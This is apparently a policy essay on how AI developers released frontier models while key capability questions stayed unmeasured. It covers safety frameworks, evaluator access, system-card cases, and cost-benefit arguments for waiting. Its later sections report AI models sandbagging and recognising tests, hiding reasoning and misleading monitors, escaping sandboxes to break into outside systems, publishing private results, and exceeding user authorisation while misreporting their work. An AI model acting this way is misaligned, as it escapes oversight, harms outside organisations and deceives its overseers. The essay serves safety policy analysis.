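*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at SaferAI, scores the frameworks of 12 companies. The researchers drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion and did not consider system cards or other publications.

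In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a lot by copying each other. The paper deliberately uses a demanding standard, and low scores are partly to be expected in a young industry. It also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

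Two weaknesses make measurement gaps harder to see. No company scored above 10% on committing to look for kinds of risk not yet identified, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a defined limit, readers who learn that a test was inconclusive cannot predict whether the company will delay the release. Phrases such as "may consider" add to the uncertainty, because a company that uses them can still do nothing.

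A 2026 revision of the paper still scores Anthropic's May 2025 framework, although Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. More recently, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally when risks approach their limits.

### Good reports of weak tests, and the reverse

McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard, STREAM, rates the reporting of a test and not its quality. A developer could satisfy it in full by documenting every detail of a short multiple-choice quiz, even if the quiz revealed little about whether the model could help someone in a laboratory. The framework scores have the same limitation, since a company can earn credit for a capability threshold that is too high to be useful.

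*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a project that collects published test results and rates how completely developers document them. Through its Evaluation Cards site, the project asks developers for settings such as the model's reasoning budget, the maximum length of its output and the version of the software that ran the test. These details help others reproduce a result, but the paper warns of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as proof of a good test.

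A review can also underrate a company's tests, because a careful uplift study would get almost no credit if the company published only one sentence about it. Meta's sentence about Llama 3.1 could summarise a thorough study or a superficial one. The Future of Life Institute tries to fill such gaps with a survey, but four of the nine companies did not return it for the 2026 index, and the answers are still the companies' own accounts.

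A framework also cannot show whether a company keeps its promises. xAI had committed to share its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a system card and published one later. Someone outside the company needs access to the model or the company's records to find out whether a test was good or the company kept a promise.

### What outside evaluators can confirm

Outside evaluators get different depths of access, and companies rarely describe that access in comparable terms. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to work. They derived the levels partly from an EU code of practice that calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The last two columns below combine their account with what each level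 does not allow evaluators to do.

| Level | What evaluators receive | What they can confirm | What they cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, including from versions without refusals; the model's written reasoning; brief assertions about the developer's own tests; at least 20 business days | Capabilities and safeguard weaknesses that prompting brings out | Whether the developer's tests were sound; what further training would bring out |
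| AL2 | Also the ability to retrain the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers; a detailed account of the developer's methods; at least 20 business days | Capabilities that retraining brings out; whether the described methods were sound | Whether the published results match the developer's full records |
| AL3 | Also the model's internal computations; a breakdown of the training data; full test reports and transcripts; more than 20 business days | Whether published results match the records; some signs of sandbagging | That no dangerous capability remains undiscovered |

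AL2 would reduce the problem of weak elicitation, because evaluators could retrain the model instead of only prompting it. AL3 offers the best chance of detecting sandbagging, but as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not tried full internal access on a closed model. More access also brings risks. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and a long evaluation can delay a release or cover a version that differs from the one released. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2 safely by keeping the model on their own servers and using confidentiality agreements.

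Actual access has often been shorter than even AL1 allows. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. SecureBio had two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic later that year, which was a large improvement, but it was studying the company's pace of research, not testing one model before release.

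A short evaluation can be enough when the model succeeds. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert human scores SecureBio had on fixed tests of biological knowledge, and more time would not have overturned that result. The model also did well on longer tasks that required it to act as an agent, but SecureBio called those results less conclusive. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, so readers can see such qualifications even if the developer leaves them out.

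## Release decisions taken while capabilities were unmeasured

Between May 2025 and late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI several times had to decide whether and how to release a new model before they had answered an important question about its capabilities. They sometimes added safeguards, sometimes restricted access, and sometimes released the model on evidence they themselves called weak. Their system cards and public statements record what they knew at the time, and later events provide evidence on some of the open questions.

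### Treating a model as if it had crossed the threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

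In the system card, Anthropic reported how Opus 4 did on its biology tests and which results would have raised or settled its concern.

| Test | Line the company drew | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times the score without AI is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times |
| First multi-step virology task | Below 50% rules out the threshold; above 80% indicates it | 83% |
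| Second multi-step virology task | Same | 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average score | Above it, as the previous model already was |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | None |

These results did not agree. In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. That ratio is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". This caution was reasonable because each average had a stated margin of 13 percentage points. If the averages shifted by that much in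 opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, which is above the upper threshold.

The trial also graded written plans, and every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters and how uplift in a test translates to the real world. It ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by government institutes in Britain and the United States.

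Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 protections before determining whether the model had reached the capability threshold for them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, as the company summarised it when announcing the decision, a model needed the higher protections if it had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below. The protections included classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, rewards for outsiders who report ways around them, and more than 100 controls against theft of the weights. They required some extra computing and blocked some legitimate requests.

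Anthropic's preparation made this decision easier. After testing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to build the protections for its next most advanced model whether or not that model would need them. A developer without protections ready would have had to delay the release or face pressure to conclude that the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. Eleven months later, the company wrote in the system card for a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it is "hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold", and it again applied strong classifiers. Anthropic also wrote there that when safeguards already keep a risk low, it may examine the threshold in less detail because the answer matters less to its overall assessment.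 This is a sensible way to allocate testing effort for a model on the developer's own servers. But precautionary classification can leave the capability unmeasured indefinitely, which would matter again if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights.

OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A model met the company's High threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were again mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, and it scored below the experts' median on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. On ten hard questions that required a thorough literature search, it answered four correctly, whereas OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought that the model could help graduate students a great deal, but that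 inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgement.

OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold, and explained its decision by saying that small improvements add up. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each new model looked only slightly better than the last, but several such improvements could together put a model over the threshold. This reasoning corrects a weakness in comparing each model only with its predecessor, which may never show a large change even if the total change is large.

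OpenAI could have closed one of the gaps with little effort by having two private sets of biology questions, 20 in all, run again. While SecureBio was testing the model on them, the product apparently changed, and the model began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches. Its scores dropped below o3's. OpenAI disclosed the problem, but the scores were still not informative about the finished product.

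Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without the safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month and gave it the same precautionary rating in almost the same words.

### Limiting who can use a model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, mainly because of a capability the company had measured. The model could find previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them without human help. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, it produced 181 working exploits in a test on Firefox flaws, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. Eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft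 and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

Anthropic was much less sure about the model's other capabilities. Mythos Preview scored so highly on many of the most objective tests that they were no longer very informative. Anthropic relied instead on trends in performance, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and the impressions of staff who had used the model. It concluded that the model could not speed up AI research enough to reach the relevant threshold, but with "less confidence than for any prior model". It had also found oversights late in the evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model, and it was not confident that it had found them all.

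These doubts did not cause the restriction. Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and it expected the risk from new kinds of biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though "with substantial uncertainty". The case is therefore weak evidence that developers limit access because of measurement gaps, but it does show that a limit adopted for one known danger also reduces exposure to dangers nobody has measured well.

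To assess whether Mythos Preview could help create new biological weapons, Anthropic had to decide what its own threshold meant. The threshold was "significant help" to groups such as a moderately well-funded team with expert support. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help. It applied a stricter standard, roughly the help a team would get from continuous access to a world-leading expert. More than a dozen specialists then rated the model from 0 to 4, and Anthropic would have considered the capability plausible if at least a third of them had given it a 4. None did, and the median rating was 2. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026 to fit the danger it had in mind, according to the policy's public version history (Anthropic, 2023). The stricter standard is probably closer to what matters, but a threshold constrains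 a developer less if the developer can decide what it means while assessing a model.

Anthropic planned to develop the necessary safeguards on a less dangerous model before it made models as capable as Mythos Preview widely available. When it later launched Claude Fable 5, it set the safeguards stricter than it would have liked and warned that they would sometimes block harmless requests. CyberScoop describes a design in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. If this design works, the public gets a new model for most purposes, while answers in the most dangerous fields come from a model whose abilities the developer has had longer to study.

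On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". One way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had gathered more evidence and now believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

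Of all these cases, Astra comes closest to a closure requirement that a developer imposed on itself. OpenAI named the gap, withheld the model and had an answer 25 days later. The question was easier to settle because the model did have the capability, which repeated break-ins to well-defended systems are enough to show. If another 25 days of attempts had failed, OpenAI would have had to decide how many failures were enough to rule the capability out.

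The answer changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes Astra as OpenAI's most capable broadly deployed model and lists new restrictions, including stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved versions and monitoring of how it uses tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features at first. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one prohibited request in twelve, which is a good reason to restrict the strongest features as well as relying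 on refusals.

Developers limited access to models long before these cases. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would misuse it, for example to write fake news. It released progressively larger versions and published the full model that November. The harms it had feared did not materialise, and The Decoder suggests this may be partly because similar models had already become available. In *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi contrasts the general caution behind the GPT-2 decision with the specific danger that Anthropic had found in Mythos Preview.

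### Releasing on evidence the developer called weak

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 without limiting access, although it had doubts about some of its own tests. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes many of the relevant passages from the system card.

One test measured whether Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions to avoid detection. Anthropic thought it had fallen far enough short of drawing out the model's full ability to undermine its confidence in the result. It also had another of its models grade 1,000 random transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately holding back. Researchers read the suspicious transcripts and found no explicit case, but Anthropic added that "sufficiently subtle unverbalized sandbagging could easily go undetected" by such a check.

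It also found that Opus 4.6 could often tell an evaluation from real use, even when it did not say so. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. This suggests that ordinary tests made the model look somewhat safer than it would be in real use, though Anthropic also considered the possibility that suspecting a test is part of how the model spots a malicious request.

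Outside testing did little to make up for these weaknesses. The UK's AI Security Institute had an early version of the model for three working days, which Zvi thinks is too short for anything except limited automated tests. He still considers the release correct, given the ASL-3 protections, but argues that the process behind the decision was breaking down and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for the next major model.

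The most consequential judgement was whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic's policy required the company to develop a case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had mitigated them. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote on February 10 that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. So five days after the release, it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

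This was a partial form of precautionary classification, since Anthropic did much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. But if the company underestimated the model, its account of how the model could cause harm might rest on the same mistake. Two months later, in the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic said it was even less confident on the same question.

### Releasing a stronger configuration without its own tests

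OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Two critics wrote that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best system in the world for some dangerous tasks, and that OpenAI had released it without any published safety tests.

They later corrected parts of this account. OpenAI had already released o3-pro in the same way in 2025, and other people had already objected to the practice. GPT-5.4 Pro is also probably not a separate model. A "Pro" version appears to run the ordinary model several times in parallel and combine or select from the results. For o3-pro, OpenAI referred readers to the o3 system card because the underlying model was the same. For GPT-5, it wrote that tests of the ordinary version were "strong proxies" for the Pro version. OpenAI has not said explicitly that GPT-5.4 Pro works this way,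 but its documentation suggests that it does.

The corrections make the omission less alarming, but they don't fully answer the objection. Running a model many times and choosing the best answer is a form of elicitation, which can change results dramatically. If OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking with at least as much computation and as good a selection method as the Pro version uses, those tests cover the Pro version too. Otherwise, some of the Pro version's capabilities remained unmeasured, or at least unreported. With GPT-5, OpenAI had also run its biological tests on the Pro version, because the model was near the High threshold in biology and parallel computation can raise scores.

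OpenAI may have run tests that it did not publish, and the critics thought a catastrophe from GPT-5.4 Pro highly unlikely, largely because OpenAI's safeguards also applied to it. This case shows that a closure or disclosure requirement must define what counts as a new release, because a developer can make a system considerably more capable without triggering a rule that covers only new weights.

### How Anthropic changed its rule for unresolved tests

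Anthropic had encountered questions it could not answer under its policy before any of these releases. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy. The original version mentioned a safety margin between a tested model and the next threshold, expressed as a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic found that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and it changed the policy to acknowledge this. It also found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best.

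Anthropic had promised to establish something that nobody could establish. It went ahead on weaker evidence, disclosed this afterwards and amended the promise. A company can do that with a voluntary policy, but not with an enforced law.

The next version of the policy handled uncertainty better on paper, because it made the stronger protections the default until Anthropic had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Opus 4 received the protections under this rule. Anthropic instead relied on subjective judgements to determine that Opus 4.6 was below the AI research threshold. One plausible reason is that the company had prepared ASL-3 protections in advance, so it could treat Opus 4 as over the biology threshold with little extra work.

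On February 24, 2026, two weeks after its statement about Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The company now publishes regular Risk Reports with an overall judgement of the danger from all its models, and it must explain how a significantly more capable model changes that judgement. It must still say whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it no longer builds its assessment around tests that rule a threshold in or out.

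There are good reasons for the change, because a yes-or-no determination can hide how close a model is to the threshold and tempts a developer to treat a doubtful test as conclusive. Readers learn more from a statement such as "low, with substantial uncertainty" than from a claim that a model is below a threshold. A later revision also authorised a trust that helps oversee Anthropic to ask for outside review of the Risk Reports. But under the old rule an outsider could, at least in principle, predict what an unresolved test would lead to, whereas the result now depends on how Anthropic weighs the uncertainty against everything else. Version 3.1, from April 2026, clarifies that the company can still pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause.

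### Holding back a model because of a known failure

OpenAI decided in September 2026 to hold off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because of behaviour it had observed. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope and authorisation users had given it, or for how it reported its work to them. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports her saying that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and having it persist when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models.

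A known failure is easier to act on than an open question because the developer can describe it, try to correct it and repeat the test. The developer then has some idea of when the delay might end. Among the cases above, only Astra was held back because of an open question about its capabilities, and further testing answered that question within weeks. There are too few cases to show a general tendency, but they give little reason to expect developers to delay a release voluntarily when no available test can answer the open question.

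By November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic apparently had further models that some of their own staff considered too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK (2026) summarises an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen sources. They said some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers, or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, and had at times been impossible to control. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us".

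The account does not establish how common this behaviour was or which models showed it. If it is accurate, the companies have a known failure that also creates new gaps in what they can measure, because testers rely partly on a model's explanations to judge whether it is performing as well as it can.

### Harm before release

Anthropic's spokesperson also told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Several incidents in 2026 support this. In July, during a test of hacking ability, two OpenAI models got out of their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week later. The company then paused the training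 of new models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and it has since deactivated the unreleased model.

In an earlier incident, an unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep test results private and published them online. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, which did not undo the publication, and redeployed it internally after improving its safeguards.

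Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. An early version of Mythos Preview also left a secured environment and posted details of how it had done so on public websites. Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview to widespread internal use on February 24 after a 24-hour review of its behaviour, the first such review it had held before internal use. It did not publish the model's system card until April.

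Closure and disclosure requirements both take effect at release, so neither would have prevented these incidents. A closure requirement could even make such incidents more likely, because developers would run more tests of dangerous capabilities, often on models without safeguards. A law that demands more testing therefore also needs to require secure testing conditions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) similarly cites the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

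### What the public record leaves out

Nobody can observe the harm that a precaution prevented. If no one has used Opus 4 to make a biological weapon, the classifiers may have stopped someone, the model may never have been capable enough, or nobody may have seriously tried. The outcome of the GPT-2 release is similarly ambiguous, because the staged release may have given people time to prepare or there may never have been much to prepare for.

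A run of releases without a catastrophe is also limited evidence that the decisions were sound. By the calculation used earlier for failed test runs, 20 releases without a catastrophe are compatible with a 14% chance of catastrophe per release, even if all 20 carried the same risk. Newer models are more capable, so the record of older ones probably makes the risk look too low.

The companies also decide what outsiders learn and when. Anthropic did not publish some of the thresholds and results from its weapons tests of Opus 4 because they were sensitive, but it shared the full assessment with its testing partners. At least ten weeks passed before OpenAI disclosed that a model had published its test results, and by then the company had already celebrated the same model's achievements in mathematics. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, and without its report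 the public might have learned of the decision later or not at all.

Most of what is known about these decisions comes from the long system cards of two companies, which include passages that make the companies look bad. The Future of Life Institute's comparison showed that some other companies mention no dangerous-capability tests, so outsiders cannot tell which questions those companies left open or whether they considered them.

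## Arguments and calculations for waiting and for releasing

In most of the cases above, the developers decided how much uncertainty to accept. A law would remove some of that discretion by requiring them to resolve the uncertainty before release, to disclose it, or to do something in between. Advocates of the first two rules disagree partly about how bad the harm could be and partly about whether anyone would learn anything by waiting.

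### The case for answering the question first

The main argument for a closure requirement is that some harms are too severe for society to learn about by suffering them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that governments have usually adapted to new technology after a disaster. The United States, for example, created the Federal Aviation Administration after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The paper argues that acting after a disaster may be too late for AI systems that pursue goals of their own. It describes a government approval system in which companies must demonstrate a model's safety through testing, threat modelling and analysis before they release it, whether on their own servers or as published weights. Aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors already need similar approval.

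Mark and Scher concede that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. This objection is serious when a developer could close a gap in two weeks and an agency would take a year to review the result, but it is weaker when the possible loss is so large that even a long delay would do less harm.

Developers also know more about their models than anyone else. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) therefore argues that developers should bear the burden of proof, so inconclusive evidence counts against release. It cites Judge Weeramantry's dissent in New Zealand's *Nuclear Tests* case. He thought it logical to shift the burden of proof to a party that threatens irreversible damage, because that party may hold most of the relevant information. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also says that developers should be responsible for demonstrating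 safety, and that governments need enough expertise to check their claims.

A critic can accept that developers know more and conclude only that they should produce the evidence, not that they must wait until it is complete. The precautionary principle does not settle whether they must wait. It holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm, and on a strong reading it shifts the burden of proof to the developer. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also describes a weaker reading, on which the principle justifies restrictions but does not require them. A legislature that accepts the weaker reading may require developers to wait, but need not. Shifting the burden of proof also has little effect without a demanding standard of proof, because if a plausible argument is enough, requiring developers to wait for complete evidence differs little from requiring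 them to disclose the evidence they have.

Another argument for requiring closure is that it removes an incentive to avoid testing. If a bad test result delays a launch, while an untested question only adds a paragraph to the system card, the developer has a reason not to run the test. Under a closure requirement, leaving the question untested also delays the launch. Developers might respond by choosing an easy test and declaring the gap closed, so the rule works only if someone other than the developer can judge the test.

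Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that nobody can justify deploying or withholding a frontier model without sufficient understanding of it, and that the evidence required rises steeply with the stakes. This supports keeping models with the most dangerous capabilities closed, but it also means that ignorance alone does not justify withholding a model. Barrett and colleagues warn that system cards may no longer show that anyone understands the system, because developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write documents. They propose that the decision-maker record what they do not understand and whether it matters. A disclosure requirement could include the same duty.

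### The case for releasing with the gap stated

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* collects support for disclosure from people who disagree about much else. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants more transparency about AI risks. Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who both work on AI policy, argue that the public cannot debate regulation without knowing what companies are building. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says disclosure is a way to check companies' claims without telling them what to do. He also complains that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework", which is a problem whether the rule is to wait or to release.

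Supporters of disclosure can also support stricter rules. A post on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophe from superintelligent AI, welcomes a US bill that would make developers disclose information to the government before deployment. The post, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), calls the bill a first step towards permanent oversight, which could include licensing.

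The most basic objection to waiting until every gap is closed is that developers cannot close them all. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, note that even unlimited observation may not reveal every way a system can fail. They ask how likely the next use is to produce a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. Statisticians first studied this problem for animal species. If 5 of 1,000 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is roughly 0.5%. Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the same kind of probability for AI failures. Developers can check this bound after every run and stop testing once it is low enough. With ordinary methods, such repeated checking would invalidate the guarantee.

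A law could therefore require a low bound instead of certainty. But the bound describes how often new failures occur, not how bad they are. If the bound is 0.1% and people use the model a million times a day, about 1,000 uses a day could produce a failure that nobody saw in testing. The method also needs test tasks that resemble real use or differ from it in a known way, but developers cannot know in advance what attackers will try.

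Delay also harms users, who go without the new model's benefits, and defenders, who lose time to repair software flaws. Anthropic's partners would have lost that time if they had not received Claude Mythos Preview early. A limited release addresses much of this objection, because defenders can have the model first. Everyone else still has to wait, and someone must decide who counts as a defender.

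Rivals may release a similar model anyway, in which case one developer's delay prevents little harm and gives up the benefits of release. But every developer can say this about the others, and if they all act on it, they all release. A law that binds all developers in one country solves the problem there but not abroad, which is why the MIRI post calls for the bill to address international agreements. The argument also supports a release only if the rival's model is about as dangerous and as easy to misuse, so a rival's hosted model with strong safeguards does not justify publishing weights.

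Finally, people's use of a system reveals things that tests do not. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". This argument is good when harms show up early and the developer can stop them, but poor for a biological weapon, which the developer might learn about only after someone had used it.

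### What a test is worth

A test's value of information is how much the test is expected to improve a decision. This value is zero if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly observes that the practical value of dangerous-capability evaluations depends on whether their findings inform deployment decisions.

An invented example shows how to compare waiting with releasing. A model has a 10% chance of being above a capability threshold. If it is and the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards, the loss is 100. Strong safeguards reduce that loss by 90% but add a loss of 4, for instance from extra computing and blocked legitimate requests. Waiting to test the model adds a loss of 3. The test detects 80% of dangerous models and raises no false alarms. The developer uses strong safeguards if the result is positive and ordinary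 ones otherwise.

| Decision | Expected cost if strong safeguards cost 4 | Expected cost if they cost 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Release with ordinary safeguards | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 10 |
| Release with strong safeguards | 4 + 0.10 × 10 = 5 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| Test first | 3 + 0.08 × (4 + 10) + 0.02 × 100 = 6.12 | 3 + 0.08 × (8 + 10) + 2 = 6.44 |

In the last row, 0.08 is the probability that the model is dangerous and the test catches it, and 0.02 is the probability that it is dangerous and the test misses it.

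When strong safeguards cost 4, the developer should use them immediately. This is precautionary classification, and its expected cost is 1.12 lower than that of testing first. When strong safeguards cost 8, testing first has the lowest expected cost. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but a negative result lets the developer skip the strong safeguards, which saves more when they cost more. A free test would reduce the expected cost from 5 to 3.12 in the first case and from 9 to 3.44 in the second. The information is therefore worth 1.88 in the first case and 5.56 in the second, and since the test costs 3, it is worth running only in the second. Testing first becomes the better choice when strong safeguards cost more than about 5.2.

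If strong safeguards cost less than about 2, even a free test is worthless, because a negative result would still leave a 2.2% chance that the model is dangerous, which is enough to justify the safeguards. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it said it might examine a threshold in less detail if safeguards already kept the risk low.

A test can also be of little use if its result no longer applies when the decision is made. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, makes this point about trials of new tools. A firm may spend a lot on a trial and learn only about an interface that has changed by the time it must decide. Testing an early version of a model can waste money in the same way if the released version behaves differently.

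In this example, a law that always required the test would waste money when safeguards are cheap, while one that required only disclosure would allow release with ordinary safeguards, the most expensive choice in both columns.

### When a release cannot be undone

The strong safeguards in the example work only while the developer controls the model, because anyone who has the published weights can run it without them. If the safeguards prevent none of the loss after publication, publishing with them gives a total loss of 4 + 10 = 14, which is worse than publishing without them.

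This makes testing first much more attractive. Suppose the developer publishes the weights if the test result is negative, and keeps the model on its servers with strong safeguards if it is positive. The expected loss is then 6.12, as before, plus 8% of whatever society loses by not having the weights. Publishing at once has an expected loss of 10, so testing first is better unless society loses more than about 48 by not having the weights.

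The developer could also host the model now and decide about the weights later. Economists have studied such choices since Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If a dam would destroy a wilderness, and people may learn more about the wilderness's value, waiting has an extra benefit because they can still build the dam later but could never restore the land. This benefit is called quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

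Waiting has quasi-option value only if the outcome is uncertain, release is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more. If nobody has a method for closing a gap in measurement and none is likely to appear, waiting delays the benefits of release and brings no information. Quasi-option value is thus a strong argument for waiting six months for the results of a laboratory trial, but a weak one for waiting indefinitely for a method to detect sandbagging. A permanent ban on release might still be right when no method is likely to appear, but only if the expected harm of release exceeds the benefit.

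Sunstein (2006) applies the idea to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. He argues that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For catastrophes, he separately recommends special precautions against the worst case. However, an option can cost more than it is worth. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a patient dies before a model helps to find a treatment.

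Even a hosted release is partly irreversible, because users keep what they learn from it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) likewise treats research as irreversible, because people who have learned to build bombs will always know how.

How much irreversibility matters depends on where the evidence comes from. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a regulator who chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. Wider adoption in the first period makes any harm more likely to become visible before the second. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period but also causes damage of 5 if the technology is harmful, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, the regulator should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 20%.

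If the regulator can reverse adoption, the payoffs in Gans's model justify full adoption up to a probability of harm of about 32%, because finding out whether to continue is worth the risk of a bad first period. (The formula printed in the manuscript gives a higher limit because of a sign error.) If adoption is irreversible, the limit is about 12%. In that case, at a probability of 15%, the regulator should begin with about 73% adoption and expand if no harm appears.

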